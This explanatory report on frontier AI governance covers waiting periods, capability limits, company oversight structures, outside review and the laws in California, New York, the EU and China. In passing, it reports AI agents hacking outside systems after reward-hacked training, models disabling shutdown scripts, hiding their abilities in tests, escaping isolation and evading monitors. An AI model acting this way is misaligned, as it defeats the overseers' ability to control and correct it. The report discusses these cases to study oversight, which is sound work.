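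A waiting period before researchers use a new model delays the next model by less than the length of the wait, because they can keep working with the old model's help. Suppose they need 120 days to build the next model with the old model's help and 60 days with the new model's. During a 14-day wait they complete 14/120 of the work, or about 12%. The new model then helps them finish the other 88% in 53 days. The total is 67 days, 7 more than with no wait.

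| Waiting period | Days to build the next model | Added delay | Most times a year that one model could help build the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0 days | No fixed limit |
| 14 days | 67 | 7 days | 26 |
| 60 days | 90 | 30 days | 6 |
| 90 days | 105 | 45 days | 4 |

The last column shows the best argument for a waiting period, which is that it has little effect while development is slow but limits how fast the feedback loop can run if AI becomes extremely good at AI research. A 14-day waiting period sets only a very loose limit.

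In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers the offer hopelessly inadequate and compares it to a driver near a cliff in thick fog who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a worrying level. Even if every day of waiting delayed development by a full day, six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. That criticism is fair for the voluntary version, but under the proposed law six waits could add up to 540 days, much closer to the extra year or two that Amodei wants.

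Anthropic's wait covers only research meant to make future models more capable, so its staff can use a new model for safety research immediately. This is sensible, though some research serves both purposes. For example, a better method for finding errors in training data could make the next model both safer and more capable.

Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently didn't expect the measures to cost Anthropic much. That suggests Anthropic could afford to do more, but also that these steps are a poor test of whether it would accept a costly delay.

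### OpenAI's limits on capability

OpenAI proposed limiting how capable models become, whereas Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly developers can use them. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

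*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the reasoning that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding. OpenAI's proposed limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Whether that is right depends on the details OpenAI fills in. A movable limit can still restrain developers if they specify in advance what evidence would allow them to move it, but not if they can decide afterwards that their safeguards are good enough.

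OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure progress toward such limits on November 22. The measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. For each token in a test text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. For a text of N tokens, with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

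perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The loss is about 1.04 and the perplexity about 2.83. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI measures its models on private code that it keeps out of their training data. The Rupture Brief reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and says models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses the formula above, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki proposed a first limit that developers shouldn't cross until their ability to monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

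Perplexity has several advantages. It changes smoothly, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning makes the model more capable. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computing power would miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called it a good candidate for one of several measures and thanked OpenAI for publishing figures that could help its competitors.

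Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that loss can't show what a model gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of the evidence, a comparison of loss with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

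| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that set the minimum loss at 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. The Hugging Face incident supports this concern, because OpenAI traced the agents' behaviour partly to cheating that reinforcement learning had rewarded.

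The companies' figures also can't be compared directly, because each company tests its models on its own code. A shared test would help, but only if the companies also counted text in the same way. If two models each give a passage a total log probability of −1,000, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.80. Measuring the loss per character would remove this difference, and an independent body could keep the test text secret so that nobody trained on it.

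Those changes would make perplexity fairer, but they wouldn't fix the problem with reinforcement learning. Kaplan wants to combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. That approach is better, even though it gives companies more to argue about. Perplexity could still serve as an early warning, which would prompt inspectors to examine a model closely before its developer trained it further.

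### Competition with China and the charge of regulatory capture

Opponents argue that a US slowdown would help China. The payoff table applies to countries too, and a state that fell behind might lose military power as well as customers. Amodei accepts much of this argument. He opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

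The risk of smaller delays depends on how large a lead the United States has. In the earlier example, a 90-day wait slows each new model by 45 days, so the total delay would reach 180 days after four models. If Chinese developers are only months behind, that could be most of the American lead. Amodei proposes slowing China in other ways. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports three bills to tighten chip controls and thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

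Competition is the strongest argument against pausing when the main danger is an enemy with better AI, but a much weaker one when the main danger is loss of control, because a country gains little by being first to build a system it can't control. China's government would have the same reason to avoid such a system, so some agreement is possible. The White House has already taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though a hotline is far easier to arrange than inspections of each other's data centres.

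Another objection is that the plans serve the companies that wrote them. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. Large companies can afford audits more easily than new competitors can, and a slowdown helps whoever is ahead when it begins. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doubted that the industry should police itself.

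Some parts of Amodei's plan don't fit the accusation well. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want companies to escape liability just because they complied with a federal law. A company that only wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite. But a sincere proposal can still favour its author. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers far from the frontier and having people without a financial interest in the companies set the limits.

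### What a joint pause would have to verify

In the payoff table, a developer still gains by breaking an agreement to wait, so a joint pause will hold only if the others can find out about a breach in time to respond. Suppose A and B face the same choice every three months for a year. If both wait throughout, each gets 32 points (4 × 8). If A goes ahead from the start and B follows as soon as it finds out, A's total depends on how long B takes to find out.

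| When B discovers that A is cheating | A's total over the year |
|---|---|
| After 3 months | 16 |
| After 6 months | 24 |
| After 9 months | 32 |
| Never during the year | 40 |

With these numbers, cheating is a bad bet if inspectors discover it within six months. Inspectors would have to be much faster if a few months of secret progress could produce a decisive lead.

What inspectors need to check depends on what the developers have promised. For example, they can't tell from a finished model's perplexity how a company uses it, or from a count of chips whether those chips are serving customers or training a new system.

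| Promise | What inspectors would need to see | How a developer might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| No new large training run | What the company's large groups of chips are doing, including rented ones | Splitting the run between sites or using undeclared chips |
| No further reinforcement learning | Records of every change to the weights of frontier models | Calling the work routine product maintenance |
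| No use of a new model for capability research during a waiting period | When training ended and which teams used the model | Describing capability research as safety research |
| No model above a capability limit | Independent tests of every frontier model, including unreleased ones | Hiding a model or making it perform badly in the tests |

Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators could talk to staff and follow a project from day to day, which would make it harder for a developer to keep up a false description of its work. They couldn't see a project in a building they didn't know about, so an agreement would also need an independent account of where the most advanced chips are. That account would probably be the hardest part of an agreement between the United States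 and China, because each government would have to let the other learn about facilities it considers vital to its security.

The parties would also have to agree on how the pause ends. If it lasts for a fixed period, developers can wait without fixing anything. If it lasts until every developer has adequate safeguards, the slowest company can hold up all the others. A better rule would let each developer resume once independent evaluators confirm it has met a standard everyone accepted beforehand. The first to meet it would gain an advantage, which would give every company a commercial reason to finish its safeguards quickly.

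## Who checks the developer

A joint pause would need inspectors who can enter a company and read its records, but no frontier developer has to admit such inspectors today. The companies' own employees do most of the checking, and a handful of outside organisations examine what the companies agree to show them. Laws in California, New York and Europe have begun to add duties that a company can't drop by rewriting its policy.

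### Who can overrule whom

At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer runs the safety policy. The officer approves decisions to develop or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, makes sure the work has enough resources and decides what unclear wording means. The officer also receives complaints that the company has broken the policy, which creates a conflict of interest because the same person interprets and applies it. To reduce this conflict, the company lets staff complain instead to an executive who doesn't report to the officer, and requires that any complaint about the officer go to at least one board member.

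The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust sit above the officer and the chief executive. Anthropic created the Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company could choose a majority of its directors, but the safety policy gives the Trust a limited role. The chief executive and the officer approve each Risk Report before sharing it and their decisions with the board and the Trust. The board and the Trust have to approve a report themselves only if the argument about marginal risk plays a major role in it. To stop a release in other cases, the Trust would have to act through the directors it chose, who could replace the chief executive, and this would be slow.

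The Trust has more direct control over outside scrutiny. The people who review Anthropic's Risk Reports need its approval, and it can demand a review of any report or part of one. The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and senior leaders decide, but the Safety and Security Committee can overrule them. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that the committee could halt a release even if the company's own thresholds allowed it. On paper, this is a stronger check than Anthropic's, because the committee can stop a model without dismissing anyone. But directors can act only on what they are told, and in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, the warnings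 went no further than on-call staff and a security team.

### When an employee sees something wrong

Executives can also dismiss the warnings that reach them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A reporting channel therefore needs a second route for employees whose managers don't listen.

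Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches anonymously and promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly summary of reports, including unfounded ones. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must tell the board promptly and may, but need not, tell the public. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid people to criticise a company, in ways that would stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI abandoned such clauses in 2024, after reporters revealed that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign.

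California's SB 53 gives some of these protections legal force. A large developer must offer an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and brief its directors every quarter. The developer may not punish a protected employee for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

The weak point of California's new whistleblower protections is who qualifies for them. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility. The final text protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a problem may not qualify, and contractors don't. The contractors who used Anthropic's models without biological weapons filters were well placed to notice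 that the filters were missing, but the new protections would have covered hardly any of them. An older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be lawbreaking, though it helps less when something is dangerous but legal.

### What outside reviewers see and when

Anthropic has published the most detailed rules for outside review. Reviewers receive the full Risk Report, except for anything Anthropic must withhold to comply with the law or preserve its legal rights. They then publish their view of the reasoning, say which claims they disagree with and judge whether the public version withholds too much. They may criticise both the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review, but they may not reveal confidential details such as a model's size, cost or design.

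Under Anthropic's independence rules, neither a reviewing organisation nor the people doing the work may have a financial interest in the company, and those people may not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Anthropic also says it should avoid reviewers whose income and reputation depend entirely on continued work for AI companies.

The timing is less satisfactory, because reviewers' criticism can arrive after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have made their decision. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days, so their comments can come 37 days after the directors first saw the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers the report, and may later require this. It may also divide a report among several reviewers by subject,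 in which case no reviewer has to judge the whole argument.

Anthropic must arrange a public or private review whenever the Trust requests one. Otherwise, review is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses its threshold for automated research, and the public version leaves out so much that a reader couldn't meaningfully assess its conclusions. In August 2026, Anthropic held that its models were below the threshold, so this rule didn't apply to that month's report. In November, the company announced that it had met the threshold, but it based this on its overall pace of research and what it expected from future models. Because the rule depends on the models a report covers, Anthropic could argue that it still doesn't apply. The next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, should show how the company has interpreted the rule.

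METR wrote most of the reviews with published conclusions. Four of its five covered Anthropic: its case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to commit catastrophic sabotage, its February and August 2026 conclusions about automated research, and the speed of its research in October. METR agreed that the risk was low in the sabotage case and in August, but it found the February evidence inadequate and thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by the summer. The fifth found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

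These reviews were useful. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic on a question that mattered to the company, and OpenAI extended its monitoring after METR tested it. But none of the five reviews covers biological weapons, and much of the world's outside scrutiny depends on METR, which has limited staff. A developer that disliked METR's conclusions could stop inviting it.

Outside reviewers can find bad reasoning by reading a company's report, but they are unlikely to find facts the company doesn't know. Readers of Anthropic's documents couldn't have learned that its filters were off for contractor traffic, because the people writing the documents thought the filters were on. An auditor would have had to sample the traffic to find out. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside check of whether it followed its main procedures, but the check doesn't cover whether the company's conclusions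 were right.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control, each of which checks the ones before it. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the monitoring that OpenAI was not running before the Hugging Face breach.

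| Layer | What the accord asks for | How it might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment in training and deployment, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways | A monitor watches the agents during the test |
| 2 | An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix problems | The team notices that nobody has turned the monitor on |
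| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | The auditor finds that other tests lack monitoring too |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all the others | Directors insist on a repair before testing resumes |

Banks use a similar arrangement, and it makes sense for AI developers because most of the failures in 2026 involved a control that people wrongly assumed was working. The second layer may be the most useful of the four because it is cheap and a company can start it immediately.

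The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as "morally binding". A signatory that never hires an auditor would therefore break its promise without violating any new rule. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and according to the text, it may eventually make sense to put the measures into law. Basu reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) called the White House's move toward self-regulation a positive step in many ways but said it left other governance questions unanswered.

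California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A signatory could therefore give the accord legal weight by writing the four layers into its framework.

### What the laws require

California first considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, draws heavily on that report. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and much larger penalties.

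Industry was divided over the new bill. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) listed Anthropic as a supporter and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as an opponent. Amendments removed assessments of risks from internal use from the public disclosures, so the state now receives confidential summaries instead. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

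New York's RAISE Act originally went further by banning the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it in December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), Illinois has since enacted a law that also relies on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

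The EU's AI Act is binding, and the voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply with it. A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to meet the Act's requirements and show how it does so. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
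| Who must comply | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; the heaviest duties apply above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers, defined in much the same way | Developers of models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Publish a framework and follow it; answer to a new office in the state's financial regulator | Assess and reduce systemic risks; under the Code, give the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model |
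| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ more than the duties do. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which would hardly matter to a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, since it earns that much in less than 11 minutes. A European fine of 3% of yearly revenue would cost the same company $1.5 billion, or nearly 11 days of revenue. The American laws may still influence companies, because an official finding that a developer had ignored its own safety framework would embarrass it before customers and investors.

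The incident rules matter as much as the fines, because a government can't respond to incidents it never hears about. SB 53 counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A theft that hurt nobody would fall outside that definition, even though it would be too late to get the weights back. Europe's Code treats the theft of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, which a company must report within five days. It is also doubtful whether the Hugging Face attack would count in California. Because nobody was injured, it would have to qualify under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk.

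The Code is also stricter about outside evaluation. A signatory must use independent evaluators unless its model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or the signatory has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. California only requires a large developer to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

### How OpenAI turned its policy into a legal document

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework as both the safety framework that California requires and the public summary of the framework that Europe's Code requires. Many of its provisions closely follow the legal rules.

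| Legal rule | What OpenAI's document provides |
|---|---|
| Europe's Code names four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control | OpenAI covers the same four |
| California requires a company to publish material changes and its reasons within 30 days | OpenAI will publish both within 30 days |
| California and the Code require regular reviews of the framework | OpenAI will assess it at least every 12 months |
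| The Code requires companies to keep reports on their most capable models up to date | OpenAI will decide every six months whether an update is necessary, with several exceptions |

In some respects, the law made OpenAI disclose more than it had voluntarily. Its Preparedness Framework has no threshold for misalignment, but the document the law required has three tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the second tier when it can reliably evade detection across a variety of tests, and the third when people can no longer rely on monitoring to notice that it is escaping their control. Outsiders now have a definition they can criticise, though OpenAI calls most of this exploratory and says it is still at an early stage in assessing manipulation.

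The second and third capability tiers for cyberattacks in OpenAI's legal document closely match High and Critical in its Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI could draw on years of voluntary work. The document also requires OpenAI to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that judgement. This useful practice, taken from safety cases, gives a regulator something to check later.

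The drawback is that California can fine a company for breaking promises in its framework but not for leaving them out, so a careful lawyer will make as few firm promises there as the law allows. OpenAI writes that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts, a sentence it could hardly violate, and its framework applies to internal use only "in some cases". OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the document.

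OpenAI and Anthropic keep their voluntary policies separate from their legal documents, which lets them experiment without risking a lawsuit over every revision. It also means their most ambitious promises are probably the hardest to enforce. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by specifying what a framework has to promise, such as a minimum amount of outside testing.

### What is still missing in California and Britain

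The most thorough study of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. It starts from an evidence dilemma. Governments that regulate too early may lock in rules that don't work, but serious harm may occur while they wait for better evidence. SB 53 is meant to resolve this dilemma by making companies produce the evidence. An earlier Carnegie commentary, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), also presented the law as a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

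Ziosi and colleagues broadly support the law's approach and call it "a critical first step", but they want California to have more organisations able to evaluate models, more complete reports of serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. They also warn that early decisions, such as how much detail a framework must contain and how officials sort incident reports, will shape the system for years. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) was harsher. It scored SB 53 against ten principles of AI governance and found only partial or vague alignment.

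Britain has no comparable law, but its AI Security Institute has good testers, who examine models before release when companies let them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a new model, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. For example, the institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 before the model launched in June, but it had no power to delay the release.

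The committee lists ten gaps in Britain's framework. They also make a good test for California's law.

| Gap in Britain | Does SB 53 fill it in California? |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Partly. It defines catastrophic risk, but not how much of it is acceptable |
| No legal power to get access to models | No |
| No independent verification of safety claims | No |
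| Too little control over internal use, training and containment | Partly. Companies must explain how they manage the risks of internal use |
| No proof of safety before release | Partly. Companies must publish a report, but their models don't have to meet a standard |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Yes, within a narrow definition |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | No |
| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, such as published weights | No |
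| Inadequate liability and redress | Mostly no. The state can fine a company, but victims gain no new right to sue |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Partly |

SB 53 mainly helps the state learn about dangers but gives it few ways to act on them. The committee wants Parliament to combine several approaches, including a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for people who misuse models, and an international convention. It also wants regulation flexible enough to keep up with the technology. Some gaps are much easier for Parliament to close than others. It could require incident reports quickly, but a power to halt deployment would have less effect on a foreign company that had already published its model's weights.

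California has begun to work on independent verification. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two further laws. SB 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors whom developers may choose to hire. An audit can count in a company's favour if someone later sues it, but does not settle the case. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither law requires developers to be audited. In September 2026, Newsom ordered officials to speed up this work and to recommend by mid-November whether the state should require independent verification, auditors inside companies and emergency shutdown switches.

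Legislators then moved quickly. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports a proposal to station independent auditors at the companies that build the most advanced models. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026), a review of bills introduced on December 7, endorses AB 1 as a way to bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start. A second bill, SB 27, would limit the pace of development.

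### Washington and Beijing

Congress has produced many proposals but no comparable law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) suggested in July that another much-discussed proposal, H.R. 9925, could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

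Much of the disagreement is about pre-emption, where a federal law replaces state laws on the same subject. Londoño (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that Senator Maria Cantwell's proposed framework would help only if it pre-empted state laws, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. The Justice Department already has a task force that targets state AI laws, including California's. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) against simply copying California's law at the federal level, and wants federal agencies to be able to set and enforce minimum safety standards.

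One good national law would be better than fifty different state laws, but a weak national law that cancelled them would remove the penalties American developers now face for ignoring their own safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments and companies broadly agree on the outline of frontier regulation but still disagree over definitions and scope, which have often held up legislation.

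China published the third version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2026. TC260, a national standards committee, wrote it under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It is advisory and carries no fines. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI must always remain under human control. It describes cases familiar from American disclosures, including models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of isolation and into real systems. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement.

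TC260 says that the makers of closed models design the safety mechanisms on their own, under opaque rules that outsiders find hard to audit. This criticism is largely true, though it also suits China, whose leading developers publish their weights. TC260 is just as direct about open models, saying that users can remove their safeguards and that nobody can fix a flaw in every copy. American and Chinese officials therefore already agree on several of the dangers, but they have no shared way to check each other's developers.

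### Is it too early for legal duties?

If lawmakers had copied Anthropic's first safety policy into a statute in 2023, the law would have bound every developer to the sixfold safety buffer and the threshold for self-copying models. Anthropic had given up both by the end of 2024. Engineers would have spent time on rules that Anthropic no longer believed in, and changing the statute could have taken years.

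This is a good argument against writing today's thresholds into law, but a much weaker one against laws like SB 53, which require a company to follow its own current framework and let it revise that framework in public. AEI defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. But a company can comply with a law like SB 53 by following a weak framework.

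Even a transparency law can go out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that California's legislators recognised this danger in SB 53 but only required an agency to report on it every year. If better methods let a developer train a dangerous model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, the model would fall below California's threshold, and legislators would have to amend the law to cover it. An agency with the power to adjust definitions could respond faster, but companies would be less certain about future rules.

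The complaint about cost is weaker for these laws than for regulation in general. The heaviest American duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a start-up that builds an app on someone else's model has nothing to file. OpenAI needed only one framework for California and Europe. Different deadlines are a nuisance, but a company can prepare for the shortest one that applies. The burden would become serious if governments made incompatible demands, such as one requiring a company to keep records that another ordered it to delete.

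The shortage of auditors is a harder problem. California's criteria for approving them are due in May 2027, and News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that lawmakers who want compulsory audits are still learning what evaluators do. Experienced people also move between the institutions involved. One expert who contributed to Carnegie's report has since gone to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to the Californian office that receives incident reports. If a law required every developer to hire an auditor next month, some would hire auditors who couldn't recognise a bad safety argument.

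But an ordinary technical auditor with access to a company's systems could check much of what went wrong in 2026, such as whether a monitor was running, whether filters covered all the traffic, and how long staff took to stop a model after an alert. Lawmakers could require these audits now and leave judgements about a model's hidden abilities to the few existing specialists until there are more.

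## How fast the policies change, and in which direction

A developer can rewrite nearly every promise in its voluntary safety policy whenever it likes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published 15 versions of their policies between September 2023 and July 2026. Some revisions required more of the companies and others less.

### Fifteen versions in three years

Most of these dates come from the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and a list on Google DeepMind's website. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives only the month for OpenAI's first framework.

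| Developer | Version | Date | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First version |
| | 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 392 |
| | 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 167 |
| | 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 44 |
| | 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 |
| | 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 37 |
| | 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 |
| | 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 27 |
| | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 43 |
| OpenAI | 1 | December 2023 | First version |
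| | 2 | April 15, 2025 | 471 to 501 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | First version |
| | 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | 263 |
| | 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | 230 |
| | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | 207 |

Anthropic published five versions of its policy in 2026, the last in July. That version, 3.4, had been in effect for 147 days on December 2 and was still the newest. The latest version Google DeepMind listed was 3.1, from late July. OpenAI announced on August 18, 490 days after its second version, that it was rewriting its framework, but it does not appear to have published the replacement by early December.

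Most of Anthropic's 2026 revisions were small. The gap between its major rewrites grew from 392 days between versions 1.0 and 2.0 to 497 days between 2.0 and 3.0. Counting policy revisions also misses rules that companies put in other documents. OpenAI published its legal framework in May 2026 and its guidelines for training runs in September, both without issuing a new Preparedness Framework.

Developers release new models more often than major versions of their safety policies. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 and had replaced it twice by November 9, or about once every 77 days. At that rate, it would release six more models in 497 days, the time between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its safety policy. OpenAI published safety findings for at least six releases under its first framework, from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5. When it classified Astra, it was still using its second framework,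 which it had published more than 16 months earlier.

A good rule, such as a promise to run filters on all traffic, can stay the same through many new models. But rules go out of date when models start to do things the company didn't plan for. Anthropic notes that when it wrote its first policy, language models were essentially chat interfaces, whereas they now use computers and carry out long tasks. Similarly, Constantin reports that most of OpenAI's framework dates to December 2023 and that OpenAI no longer thinks the framework fits the systems it is building.

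### What the revisions change

The table gives one example of each kind of change.

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| New risk covered | In October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI development |
| Risk removed | In April 2025, OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and left it to its rules for model behaviour and product use |
| Threshold redrawn | In October 2024, Anthropic turned its threshold for self-copying models into a "checkpoint", which calls for more testing but doesn't automatically require stronger safeguards |
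| Safeguard strengthened | In April 2026, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers |
| Requirement loosened | In October 2024, Anthropic allowed six months of improvements to a trained model between full rounds of testing, up from three |
| Promise turned into a goal | The 2025 policy was "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic's safety targets since February 2026 are "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |

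The older wording in the last row comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025).

A single version often makes several kinds of change. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. Version 3.0 added sabotage by AI systems to the risks it covers but removed radiological and nuclear weapons without explanation, as GovAI points out.

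Anthropic has mostly strengthened its rules on reporting and oversight, and mostly loosened its rules on what it must do before going ahead with a model. Readers can check many of the details, because its policy page links to marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.4. The page has none for version 3.0, which changed the most.

### From lists of controls to arguments

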